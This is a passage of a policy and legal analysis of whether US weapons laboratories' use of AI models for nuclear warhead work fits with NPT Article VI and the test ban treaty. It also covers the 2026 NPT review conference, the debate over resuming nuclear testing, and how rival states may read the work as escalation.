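This was deliberate. The first drafts dealt only with the spread of weapons, and disarmament entered the text once non-nuclear states joined the negotiation, according to an Arms Control Association review of a book by the law professor Daniel Joyner. In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article that listed subjects for the nuclear states to negotiate, including an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the duty to negotiate an "imperfect obligation", according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*. The final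 article omitted the list.

In August 1968, however, the same negotiating committee, with American and Soviet co-chairmen, adopted an agenda that listed an end to manufacture under a heading taken from Article VI's phrase about the arms race. Washington thus accepted that it might have to negotiate about stopping production, but not that it had to stop first.

### Pursuing negotiations or concluding them

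Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, calls Article VI perhaps the most ambiguous article in the treaty. Christopher Ford, a nonproliferation official under President George W. Bush and later on President Trump's National Security Council, finds it fairly clear. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he concluded from the text and negotiating history that states must do only what the article literally requires, which is to pursue negotiations in good faith. This is also the traditional American position.

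The International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted Article VI as requiring more than negotiation. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of their answer, which passed on the president's casting vote. They agreed unanimously, however, that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, and the court called this "an obligation to achieve a precise result".

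An advisory opinion does not bind states, and Ford considers this one legally ill-founded and incoherent as a test of compliance. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, voted for the paragraph on disarmament but wrote that it did not answer the question put to the Court. No state can conclude a treaty alone, so it would also be odd to find the United States in breach if Russia refused every American offer.

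The judges wrote that states must achieve nuclear disarmament by negotiating in good faith, so a state that had made serious offers and met only refusals would have a defence. Ford and the Court therefore differ less than they seem to. Both would examine what a government did in negotiations, but the Court would be much less tolerant of talks that were never meant to end in disarmament.

At a 2011 debate with Ford, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Joyner argued that the nuclear states were in breach of Article VI because the arms control talks held so far were not disarmament talks. Ford replied that the article is shallow and requires no specific steps towards disarmament. In the text of his remarks, *Misinterpreting the NPT* (Ford, 2011), he still praised Joyner's book as the best legal case yet for the opposing view.

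Joyner's distinction is sound but covers only part of Article VI. Treaties such as New START, which capped deployed weapons, are plainly "measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race", even if they fall short of disarmament. A government that negotiates only caps has therefore done part of what Article VI requires.

### Modernization as a sign of bad faith

Neither Ford's reading nor the Court's addresses work in weapons laboratories. The argument about that work began with a British dispute over replacing Trident, the country's submarine-based nuclear weapon system. In a December 2005 legal opinion, Rabinder Singh, a barrister, and Christine Chinkin, a law professor at the London School of Economics, concluded that replacing Trident would probably breach Article VI. They reasoned that a state that commits itself to nuclear weapons for decades rules out in advance the result it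 has promised to negotiate. The British government answered in a 2006 white paper that the article sets no timetable and doesn't prohibit a state from maintaining or renewing the weapons it has.

In a Carnegie Endowment publication, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan proposed another way to judge good faith. He borrowed from contract law the ideas that a party acting in good faith respects "the justified expectations of the other party" and does not evade the spirit of the bargain. He argued that these expectations are on record in the commitments states made at NPT review conferences. This is a better test than a general feeling that new weapons are contrary to disarmament, because one can look up what the nuclear states led others to expect.

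*Ford Responds to David Lowry* (Ford 2010) answers a British critic of modernization. Ford repeated that Article VI requires states only to "pursue" negotiations, and added that there was no upward spiral, since the United States had eliminated about three quarters of its Cold War arsenal and Russia was replacing old systems with smaller numbers of new ones. Ford also regarded better weapons factories as groundwork for further cuts.

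Modernization can evidently go along with successful arms control negotiations. The American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 now, and for much of that time the United States was designing new weapons. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate with the Soviet Union over them. The missiles arrived in 1983, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate that entire class of missiles.

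But Ford's factual argument is weaker now than it was in 2010, when he could describe China as the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that was both modernizing and enlarging its arsenal. France has since announced an increase, New START has expired without a successor, and NNSA wants many more plutonium pits. When Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021, Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu wrote a new opinion, in which they concluded that this also breached Article VI. An increase in numbers is easier to call an arms race than the replacement of one submarine missile system with another.

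### What the parties agreed in 2000 and 2010

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they aim to adopt a final document by consensus. In the 2000 document, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as one of thirteen practical steps, and promised that nuclear weapons would have a diminishing role in their security policies. The document described nuclear disarmament as something to which all parties "are committed under Article VI", which favours the Court's reading over Ford's.

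The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions and reaffirmed the undertaking. It also came closer to addressing the work of the weapons laboratories than any other agreed NPT text. The parties recognised that non-nuclear states had a legitimate interest in seeing the nuclear states constrain the "development and qualitative improvement" of their weapons and stop developing advanced new types. On Sagan's test, this is the best passage a critic of new-design warheads could cite. But it does not commit the nuclear states to stop, because a government can recognise others' legitimate interest and still put its own interests first.

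Lawyers disagree about the legal force of such documents. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a conference decision can be such an agreement if it expresses a shared view of the treaty's meaning. The 2000 sentence about Article VI might qualify. The thirteen steps look more like political commitments, and the United States has at times tried to avoid them. At a preparatory meeting in 2019, it objected to reaffirming past commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

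### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, came closest to getting a ruling. In April 2014 it applied to the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Its case against Britain also cited improvements to Britain's nuclear forces. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six cases, including the one against the United States, never began.

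On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering Article VI. The Court held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its applications, because the three governments could not have known that it specifically opposed their conduct. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British case, which the president decided with a casting vote.

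A separate suit against the United States in an American court also failed. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not enforce Article VI without further legislation and that the conduct of treaty negotiations was a matter for the president. That year Britain stopped accepting the International Court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent. No court is now likely to rule on the legal arguments of critics who say Los Alamos's work violates Article VI or of officials who deny it.

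### A new warhead under each reading

Suppose designers at Los Alamos use the OpenAI model on Venado to develop a new-design warhead, and the president approves its production.

On Ford's reading, compliance with Article VI depends on whether the United States is pursuing negotiations in good faith, not on what warheads its laboratories build. If it were failing to do so, closing the laboratories would not end the breach. A critic who accepts this reading should examine American diplomacy rather than the laboratories' use of AI.

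Under the Court's reading, the United States must achieve nuclear disarmament, which it plainly has not done. Building a new warhead seems to be a step away from that goal, but the United States can dismantle a new warhead as readily as an old one, and it has dismantled thousands of warheads. To show that a new warhead conflicts with Article VI, a critic would therefore also have to show that a state with a duty to reach a result may take no steps in the other direction on the way. The judges did not lay down such a rule. The critic might instead argue that more than fifty years is too long to take, which is a stronger complaint but again does not depend on the new warhead.

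Singh and Chinkin's argument makes the warhead relevant to Article VI. It holds if good faith covers what a state does outside the negotiations, and if this particular weapon shows an intention to keep nuclear arms indefinitely. Many lawyers would accept the first premise, but the second depends on the facts. NATO's 1979 decision shows that a new weapon can come with an offer to give it up, so the absence of such an offer is important evidence of that intention.

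Statements by American officials have strengthened the argument that the work conflicts with Article VI. Beck's aim of nuclear supremacy and Williams's wish for additional weapons without cuts are both hard to reconcile with the article's promise to negotiate disarmament. Williams prefers "capabilities race" to "arms race", but a race over what weapons can do is what states meant in 1978 by "qualitative improvement". A government lawyer would answer that Beck and Williams don't conduct negotiations, and that the State Department has offered talks.

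AI adds little to these arguments, which opponents made long before ChatGPT. In December 2006 Gusterson (2007) attended a public hearing on the Bush administration's plan for the weapons complex, which included a new pit factory, and was struck by how many speakers cited Article VI against it. AI would make a difference if it sped up the arms race, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The use of o3 that Los Alamos has described, a study of how plutonium ages, is the easiest to defend, because Singh and Chinkin's argument about Article VI was directed at replacing a weapon system. Extending that argument to upkeep would mean arguing that keeping old warheads in working order is also bad faith, which would put all five nuclear-weapon states in breach for as long as they keep any warheads.

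### The 2026 review conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The fullest record of its opening debate is *NPT News in Review* (2026), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a disarmament group that opposes all nuclear weapons. By its account, most delegations expressed concern about modernization. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, called the trend a new nuclear arms race and therefore a clear violation of Article VI. Singapore asked the nuclear states not to improve the quality of their arsenals. Rwanda wondered whether the parties were preserving the treaty or "hollowing it out".

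The nuclear-weapon states accused one another. Russia called France's planned build-up a violation of Article VI, while France said it fully complied with its disarmament obligations. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, criticised a country that exaggerates nuclear threats as a pretext for "investing trillions of dollars in nuclear modernization", without mentioning China's own programme. All three governments are improving their arsenals, so their accusations are less credible as legal opinion than those of states without nuclear weapons.

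The United States shifted the discussion to negotiations, as Ford's reading allows, instead of arguing that Article VI permits modernization. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that all five nuclear-weapon states had responsibilities under the article, and that the United States had therefore proposed talks on "strategic stability and arms control". WILPF objects that the article requires disarmament. Like Joyner's argument, this objection overlooks the article's words about ending the arms race, a goal that arms control talks could serve. The stronger criticisms are that the United States did not take up Russia's proposal to keep to the New START limits for another year, and that Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, found the American offer vague.

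The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May and revised it four times. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last versions:

| Subject | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Modernization and expansion of arsenals | Criticised | Criticism removed |
| Successor to New START | Russia and the United States should begin negotiations | "Constructive dialogue" among the nuclear-weapon states |
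| Low-yield tests and subcritical experiments | Mentioned | Removed |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Mentioned | Removed |
| Emerging technologies | Measures to reduce risks, including interference with command and control | Discussion of risks and benefits |

The reference to subcritical experiments, which squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, was the nearest the drafts came to the laboratories' work.

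Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) adds that they forced out any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. This is better evidence of a breach than anything known about Venado, and it is evidence under Ford's reading of Article VI as well as the Court's. It isn't conclusive, since a government may reject a sentence in a conference document and still negotiate elsewhere. But it is hard to point to any such negotiations, with no treaty in force between Washington and Moscow and China uninterested in the American proposal.

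The conference failed over a sentence in the last draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the nuclear states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. According to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Because it was not adopted, the 2010 document, with its passage on qualitative improvement, is still the latest that the parties have agreed on.

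Delegations in New York often raised AI, but in connection with command and control. Thailand warned that AI in nuclear systems risked "unintended, automated escalation", and Malta spoke of AI-enabled command systems. The African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and the states that support the prohibition treaty all called for full human control. WILPF, which does not claim that its summary of the general debate is complete, mentions no delegation that objected to AI in warhead design. The United States and Russia both promised in their reports to the conference to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear use, but the call for human control was still dropped from the draft.

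The closest thing to the laboratory objection came a year earlier, when Brazil warned at the 2025 preparatory meeting that new technologies could fuel "qualitative and quantitative expansions of existing arsenals", according to Alvira (2025), *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*. But Brazil was speaking of AI in command and control and of weapons in space. The draft of the failed 2022 conference included a request that states refrain from uses of new technology that could increase nuclear risks, according to King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. A critic could stretch those words to cover warhead design, but nobody defined them.

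Campaigners also treat weapons modernization and AI as separate subjects. In a declaration for the conference, WILPF's disarmament working group (2026) wrote that developing new types of weapons contradicts Article VI, and raised AI separately, as a danger in command systems. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, a disarmament group, likewise concentrates on command systems in *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT*. The claim that AI in the weapons laboratories breaches Article VI combines two complaints that most governments and campaigners make separately. Many of them would probably agree with it, since they already object to modernization by any means.

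### The prohibition treaty and the companies

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt on 7 July 2017, bans its parties from ever developing, producing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. Article VI contains no such ban. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty to the Court's opinion and to Article VI, and the treaty's supporters say it helps to fulfil that article. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and by Mexico's count at the 2026 conference 74 states had joined, none of them nuclear-armed. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. Because the United States is not a party, the treaty places no duty on Los Alamos.

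The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could affect the companies that supply Los Alamos. Under Article 1, a party may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and "anyone" includes governments that have not joined. Under Article 5, each party must also prevent and punish banned activity by people, or on territory, under its jurisdiction. An AI company with staff in a country that has joined could therefore come under that country's law, even though the company's headquarters and customer are American.

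Ireland is a party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, passed a law in 2019 to make breaches a crime, and has offices of both OpenAI and Anthropic in Dublin. If an engineer there adapted a model for Los Alamos, knowing that designers would use it on a warhead, that would look like assistance in any ordinary sense of the word. An engineer who improved a ChatGPT feature used by millions of people would have a much weaker connection to the weapon, even if the feature also ended up in the laboratory's copy. The treaty doesn't define "assist" or state how much the helper must know, and no court has yet had to decide.

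The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids possession as well as development, so helping the United States to keep old warheads reliable is as much a problem as helping it to design new ones. An Irish engineer therefore could not defend the work by arguing that it only maintains existing warheads, although the distinction between maintenance and new designs matters a great deal under Article VI.

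A prosecution is still unlikely. Irish police would need to show what the model did on a classified American computer, and the US government would not tell them. The companies can also avoid the problem easily. Work on classified systems requires an American security clearance, which normally only US citizens can get, so the employees most directly involved in the weapons work are probably already in the United States.

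## Does AI simulation make nuclear testing less likely or more?

The weapons laboratories simulate nuclear explosions because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Officials say AI protects the test ban because a government that can predict how its warheads will behave does not need to test them. Some critics reply that good simulation lets designers keep developing weapons as they would without a ban. Others think it will tempt designers to develop warheads that somebody will eventually want to test.

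### Machines in exchange for explosions

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, opposed further nuclear tests. He thought "simple laboratory methods" could answer any remaining questions, according to Vox. Instead, the United States carried out 1,030 of the 2,056 known test explosions, more than any other country, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). It stopped testing in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium.

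The Clinton administration then had to decide what kind of permanent ban to seek. The Pentagon at first favoured a treaty that would allow explosions of up to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratories wanted a limit of somewhat under 1,000 tons, which would have let them check that the first stage of a two-stage warhead worked. In August 1995 President Clinton chose to seek a ban on explosions of any size. The account of this debate comes from *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026). Mark Schneider is a former Pentagon official who supports new tests and regards Clinton's decision as a mistake.

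Clinton's conditions for the treaty were that the United States would pay for stockpile stewardship and keep the ability to resume testing, and that the president would be prepared to withdraw if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a type of warhead essential to deterrence. The laboratories gave up nuclear test explosions and received faster and faster supercomputers, the X-ray machines at Los Alamos and the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, though no document describes this as a trade. Venado and its AI models are recent additions to the stewardship programme.

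### Existing warheads

Simulation lets the laboratories repeat a weapon's explosion with small changes, such as moving a crack in one component slightly. They couldn't do this with real tests, which destroyed the device being measured. Gary Grider spoke of blowing up a simulated faulty warhead "1000 different ways", which is nearly as many explosions as the United States carried out in 47 years of real testing.

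Vox reports that the records of those real explosions are now used to train AI, but doesn't specify which models. OpenAI trained o3 before the laboratories received it, so the records can't have shaped that training. Laboratory staff could give o3 test records to read, or train smaller networks on them. The Genesis plan to digitise the archive suggests that much of it is not yet in a form computers can use.

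Even so, the officials have a good case that the warheads now in service don't need explosive tests. Bob Webster told Vox that the laboratory now does calculations "I could only dream of" in the testing years. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who opposes new tests, as saying that the United States understands its weapons "much better today than it ever did" when it was exploding them. Each year since 1996, the energy and defense secretaries have formally confirmed that the country can do without explosive tests, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026), written for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control research project.

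The laboratories have a financial interest in saying they can do without nuclear testing, because the stockpile stewardship program pays for their machines. But their directors would damage their reputations if they vouched for a weapon that later proved faulty, and in the 1990s the laboratories asked to keep some testing. Their judgement that they can do without it therefore carries some weight.

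### The objection from the 1990s

In 1997 Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published *End Run*, a criticism of the stewardship programme. They argued that its computers and experimental machines would let the laboratories go on designing nuclear weapons under the test ban, so the treaty would stop the explosions but not weapons development.

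During negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States proposed allowing explosions equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Other delegations objected that, with its advanced technology, the United States could learn a lot about weapon design even from explosions that small, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Countries with less advanced technology wanted higher limits. Russia wanted up to 10 tons, and France reportedly wanted 100 to 300 tons. The final treaty allowed none of these explosions, but it did not reduce the American lead in computing.

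Paine and McKinzie were partly right. In 1997, the year of their report, the United States fielded the B61-11, an older bomb in a hardened case that lets it burrow into the ground before it explodes. It gave the military a new capability without a nuclear test. The later B61-13 is another variant of an existing bomb. But the nuclear parts in such variants are close to ones the country has tested, and designers didn't need advanced simulation to know that those parts worked. No warhead with newly designed nuclear components has entered service since the objection was made. Congress, money and the end of the Cold War may explain this as much as the limits of the computers do.

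If Paine and McKinzie are right, AI makes testing less likely, because designers who trust their computers won't ask for a test. They object that the test ban then achieves less. The Arms Control Association (2025) values the taboo on testing partly because it "impedes the development of new and more advanced nuclear warhead designs". The taboo has this effect only while simulation is a poor substitute for a test, so every improvement in simulation weakens the effect, with or without AI.

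### Designs unlike any the country has tested

Nuclear Watch New Mexico has the opposite worry, that simulation is not good enough. It argues that the United States cannot fully test new-design warheads while the moratorium lasts, so the country will either deploy weapons it trusts less or resume testing.

A model can fit its data well and still be badly wrong outside the range the data cover. For example, the formulas *y* = *x*² and *y* = 3*x* − 2 give identical answers when *x* is 1 or 2 and differ by at most 0.25 in between. A scientist with slightly noisy measurements from that range could not tell which was correct, but at *x* = 4 the first gives 16 and the second 10. Similarly, the old tests can show that a model works for warheads like the tested ones without revealing large errors for warheads that differ more.

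Weapons codes predict better than a simple curve because they include the laws of physics, which hold for any design. But some processes, such as the way materials mix as they implode, are too complicated to calculate exactly. Scientists approximate these processes and have adjusted the approximations to match old tests, and an adjustment that works for one family of designs may not work for another. A neural network trained on thousands of runs of such a code will reproduce the code's errors and introduce new ones. Unless its makers build in a warning, it will also give predictions for unfamiliar designs with no sign that those predictions are less reliable.

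In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test of a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield the equivalent of about six million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Today's codes are far better, and no one would repeat that error. But a more powerful computer would not have helped in 1954, because the mistake was in the physics the scientists gave it.

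To decide whether a prediction is good enough to certify a warhead, laboratory directors use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin, *M*, is the gap between a part's predicted performance and the minimum required. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off that prediction might be. The directors want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1.

As an example with invented figures, if the second stage needs at least 5,000 tons of yield from the first stage to ignite and designers expect 8,000, the margin is 3,000 tons. For a design close to tested ones, the uncertainty might be 1,000 tons, which gives a ratio of margin to uncertainty of 3. For an unfamiliar design, the uncertainty might be 4,000 tons, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The second design might work, but a careful director could not certify it.

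AI could raise the ratio of margin to uncertainty by finding designs with wider margins. This is the best reply to Nuclear Watch, since a new warhead with a very large margin might be easier to certify than an old one with a small margin. But AI could also make a design look certifiable if a neural network's error estimate is too low. A nuclear test would settle the matter, and a laboratory director who refuses to certify without one creates the pressure to test that Nuclear Watch fears. Under Clinton's condition for leaving the test ban treaty, a director's doubts could formally lead to a test.

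So far officials have avoided the need for new nuclear tests by staying close to tested designs. In 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design for the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead over one competitor, largely because its closer link to past tests made it easier to certify without a new one. But JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that year that certification was not assured, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. NNSA says the W93 will also draw on nuclear designs that the United States has deployed or tested.

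Pressure to test depends more on which warheads the government orders than on how good the AI is. A government that keeps to warhead families it has already tested has less reason to test as its models improve. The risk of testing grows if it uses AI to look for unusual designs or to make many small changes to a familiar one.

### The treaty's text

Epperson reports Stewart Prager's suggestion that American activity may now violate the test ban treaty, but not his reasoning. The treaty's text gives this suggestion little support. Article I of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define the term, but according to Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five NPT nuclear-weapon states all take it to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

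The US government went through the laboratories' work in its own analysis of the clause, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* reproduces:

| Activity | Status in the US analysis |
|---|---|
| Computer modelling | Allowed |
| Subcritical experiments | Allowed |
| Laser fusion, as at the National Ignition Facility | Allowed, because a vessel contains the energy |
| Designing, developing and producing weapons to keep the stockpile safe and reliable | Allowed |
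| Preparing a site for a test | Allowed; negotiators rejected a ban on preparations |
| A nuclear explosion of any size | Banned |

The negotiations over the test ban support the interpretation that it allows weapons development without explosions, though a government can be expected to interpret a treaty in its own favour. India wanted the ban to cover such development, and refused to sign partly because it did not.

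Prager's argument might be stronger if it relied on the preamble, where the parties recognise that ending explosions, "by constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", is an effective step towards disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* gives the American view, which is also the natural reading, that this wording describes an effect of the ban and does not prohibit improvements. The parties expected a ban on explosions to constrain new weapons, and if AI lets a country improve its weapons anyway, the ban will not have the effect they expected, even if no one breaks the treaty.

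The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and under the Vienna Convention a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect. A critic could argue that a new-design warhead breaches this duty because the treaty's purpose includes limits on new weapons. But it is hard to see how an activity that the treaty would allow once in force could defeat its purpose beforehand. The duty also lapses when a signatory makes clear that it won't join. Rusten quotes a 2025 American statement that the United States is "not currently pursuing" ratification, which leaves open whether the duty has lapsed.

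### President Trump's order and its aftermath

On 29 October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russian President Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Four days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said Trump meant "non-critical" tests, which the Arms Control Association took to mean the subcritical experiments the United States already carries out in Nevada. The White House did not confirm Wright's explanation.

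Putin ordered officials to draw up options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States went first. China said it would keep to its moratorium and urged the United States to do the same. That autumn, the annual UN resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty passed 168 to one, with the United States voting against it for the first time. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, which brought the number of states holding up the treaty's entry into force to nine.

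In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China called this an outright lie. The organisation that monitors the test ban had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tons or so that its network can reliably identify, and it could not tell what caused them. Schneider objects that the 500-ton figure assumes nobody is trying to hide a test, and that China may have set off its device in a large cavity to muffle the shock. That would explain why the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that a test took place. American officials say they have other information, which they have not published in full.

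AI hardly came up in this debate. Trump said he was responding to what other countries were doing. Robert O'Brien, his former national security adviser, had called for tests in 2024 to preserve American "technical and numerical superiority". Better simulation would not address either argument, because neither depends on doubts about American warheads. Schneider does have such doubts, and warns that without tests, a fault in a refurbished first stage could go undetected and cause it to fail. But Kimball reports that, since Trump's post, the heads of NNSA and of the command responsible for nuclear forces have both repeated that there is no technical reason to test.

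NNSA nevertheless has a deadline. According to Kimball, an internal planning document from February 2026 includes a plan to carry out the president's directive on testing before the end of 2028. The Energy Department's estimates of how long it needs to prepare suggest what such a test could be for:

| Purpose of the explosion | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| A limited explosion to send a signal or answer another country's test | 6 to 10 months |
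| A fully instrumented test of a problem in the stockpile | 24 to 36 months |
| A test to develop a new capability | Up to 60 months |

Preparation for a new-capability test that needed the full 60 months would have had to begin in 2023 for the test to take place by the end of 2028. Any explosion before then would therefore probably be a signal or a check on an existing warhead, rather than certification of a design made with AI. Kimball also cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that tests below 10 tons have little or no value for new designs.

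Even a test meant only as a signal could change what the laboratories do. They keep new warheads close to old ones largely because they cannot test, and that reason would weaken if the moratorium ended. Other countries would probably test too, and some would learn more than the United States. Rusten argues that the United States and Russia have the most to lose because they already have the most data. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so each new one would add more to its knowledge and provide more data for its AI models. An American official who values the laboratories' lead in simulation therefore has good reason to defend the test ban.

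The administration has sent mixed signals about the ban since then. On 1 May 2026 it joined Britain and France in proposing talks on better ways to detect small explosions. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection methods (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Some reports that week suggested that China had proposed the visits, which Chinese officials denied.

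On 8 October the US mission to the United Nations held an event on nuclear testing, and in its announcement the mission called the norm against tests "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that several diplomats found the American presentation confrontational and that the prospects for talks are now unclear. The laboratories still justify their computers as the way to do without tests, while the State Department argues that other countries never stopped testing.

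## Do rival states read the partnerships as escalation?

The United States has accused China of a secret nuclear test based on two faint tremors and intelligence it has not published in full. A simulation at Los Alamos gives foreign intelligence services even less evidence, because it produces no tremors. Prager and other critics say the work still fuels an arms race. Their argument has a good theory and some history behind it, but very little direct evidence so far.

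### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that arms to protect itself often makes other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. They can't be sure of its intentions, so they reasonably arm too, and the first state ends up less safe than when it started.

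Suppose North and South each have 100 warheads, and each thinks 50 must survive a surprise attack to deter one. Half of South's would survive today, so it has enough. North then installs an AI model at its weapons laboratory to study old plutonium, and South learns only that the model is there. If North is using it to design a warhead that destroys missile silos more reliably, only 40% of South's warheads would survive, and South would need 125 to be left with 50.

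Let *p* be the chance that North is designing such a warhead, *L* the harm to South of being unprepared, and *C* the cost of 25 extra warheads. South should build them if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If being unprepared is 20 times as bad as wasting the money, South should build whenever *p* is above 5%. South can therefore think North is probably harmless and still build. North, which has only been studying old plutonium, sees 25 new warheads, makes the same calculation and orders the better warhead that South had wrongly suspected it of designing.

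Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI in the laboratories fits the second condition well. If maintaining and designing weapons form a continuum, as Steve Ceccio of the Michigan project says, a foreign analyst has little chance of telling them apart.

The first condition fits less well. Jervis thought nuclear weapons generally favoured a country that only wants to be left alone, because once it is sure it can retaliate, it doesn't have to match every improvement in its rival's arsenal. In the example, South reacts only because the new warhead threatens its ability to retaliate. A less reactive explosive or a cheaper component would not threaten it. South could also wait for clearer signs, since a new warhead takes more than a decade and needs factories and flight tests that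 outsiders can partly see. But South's own warheads take years too, so if AI cut three or four years from North's schedule, waiting would become riskier.

Planning for the worse case has misled governments before. In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers with the help of satellite photographs. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of fear of the gap. Analysts could correct that mistake because satellites can photograph launchers in the open, but satellites cannot show what a supercomputer is calculating.

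### What foreign analysts can read

Much of what foreign governments know about AI in the weapons laboratories comes from what American officials have told Congress, voters or industry. In March 2024, ten months before the OpenAI agreement, NNSA released a strategy for AI in nuclear deterrence, an official document that a Chinese analyst could read. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists the uses in that strategy, including faster design and production of systems that support the stockpile, a wider search through possible designs, and certification.

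Later announcements were more combative. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the OpenAI partnership by saying threats to the nation were becoming "more complex and more pressing", and China and Russia would naturally assume the lab meant them. Tri-Valley CAREs points out that the Genesis order describes a race for technological dominance. The public budget papers show how much NNSA spends on computing but not what it computes.

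Others had compared AI efforts to the Manhattan Project before the order did. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. A few months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the project to reach advanced AI first. Both were talking about AI in general, but the department that now uses the project's name also makes nuclear warheads. A foreign planner therefore has reason to worry about the comparison, even if Wright meant it only as a measure of effort.

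### Chinese and Russian reactions

No government has publicly called the OpenAI agreement or the weapons work in the Genesis Mission an escalation. China complained at the 2026 NPT conference about American spending on nuclear modernization, but that complaint would apply equally if the laboratories used no AI.

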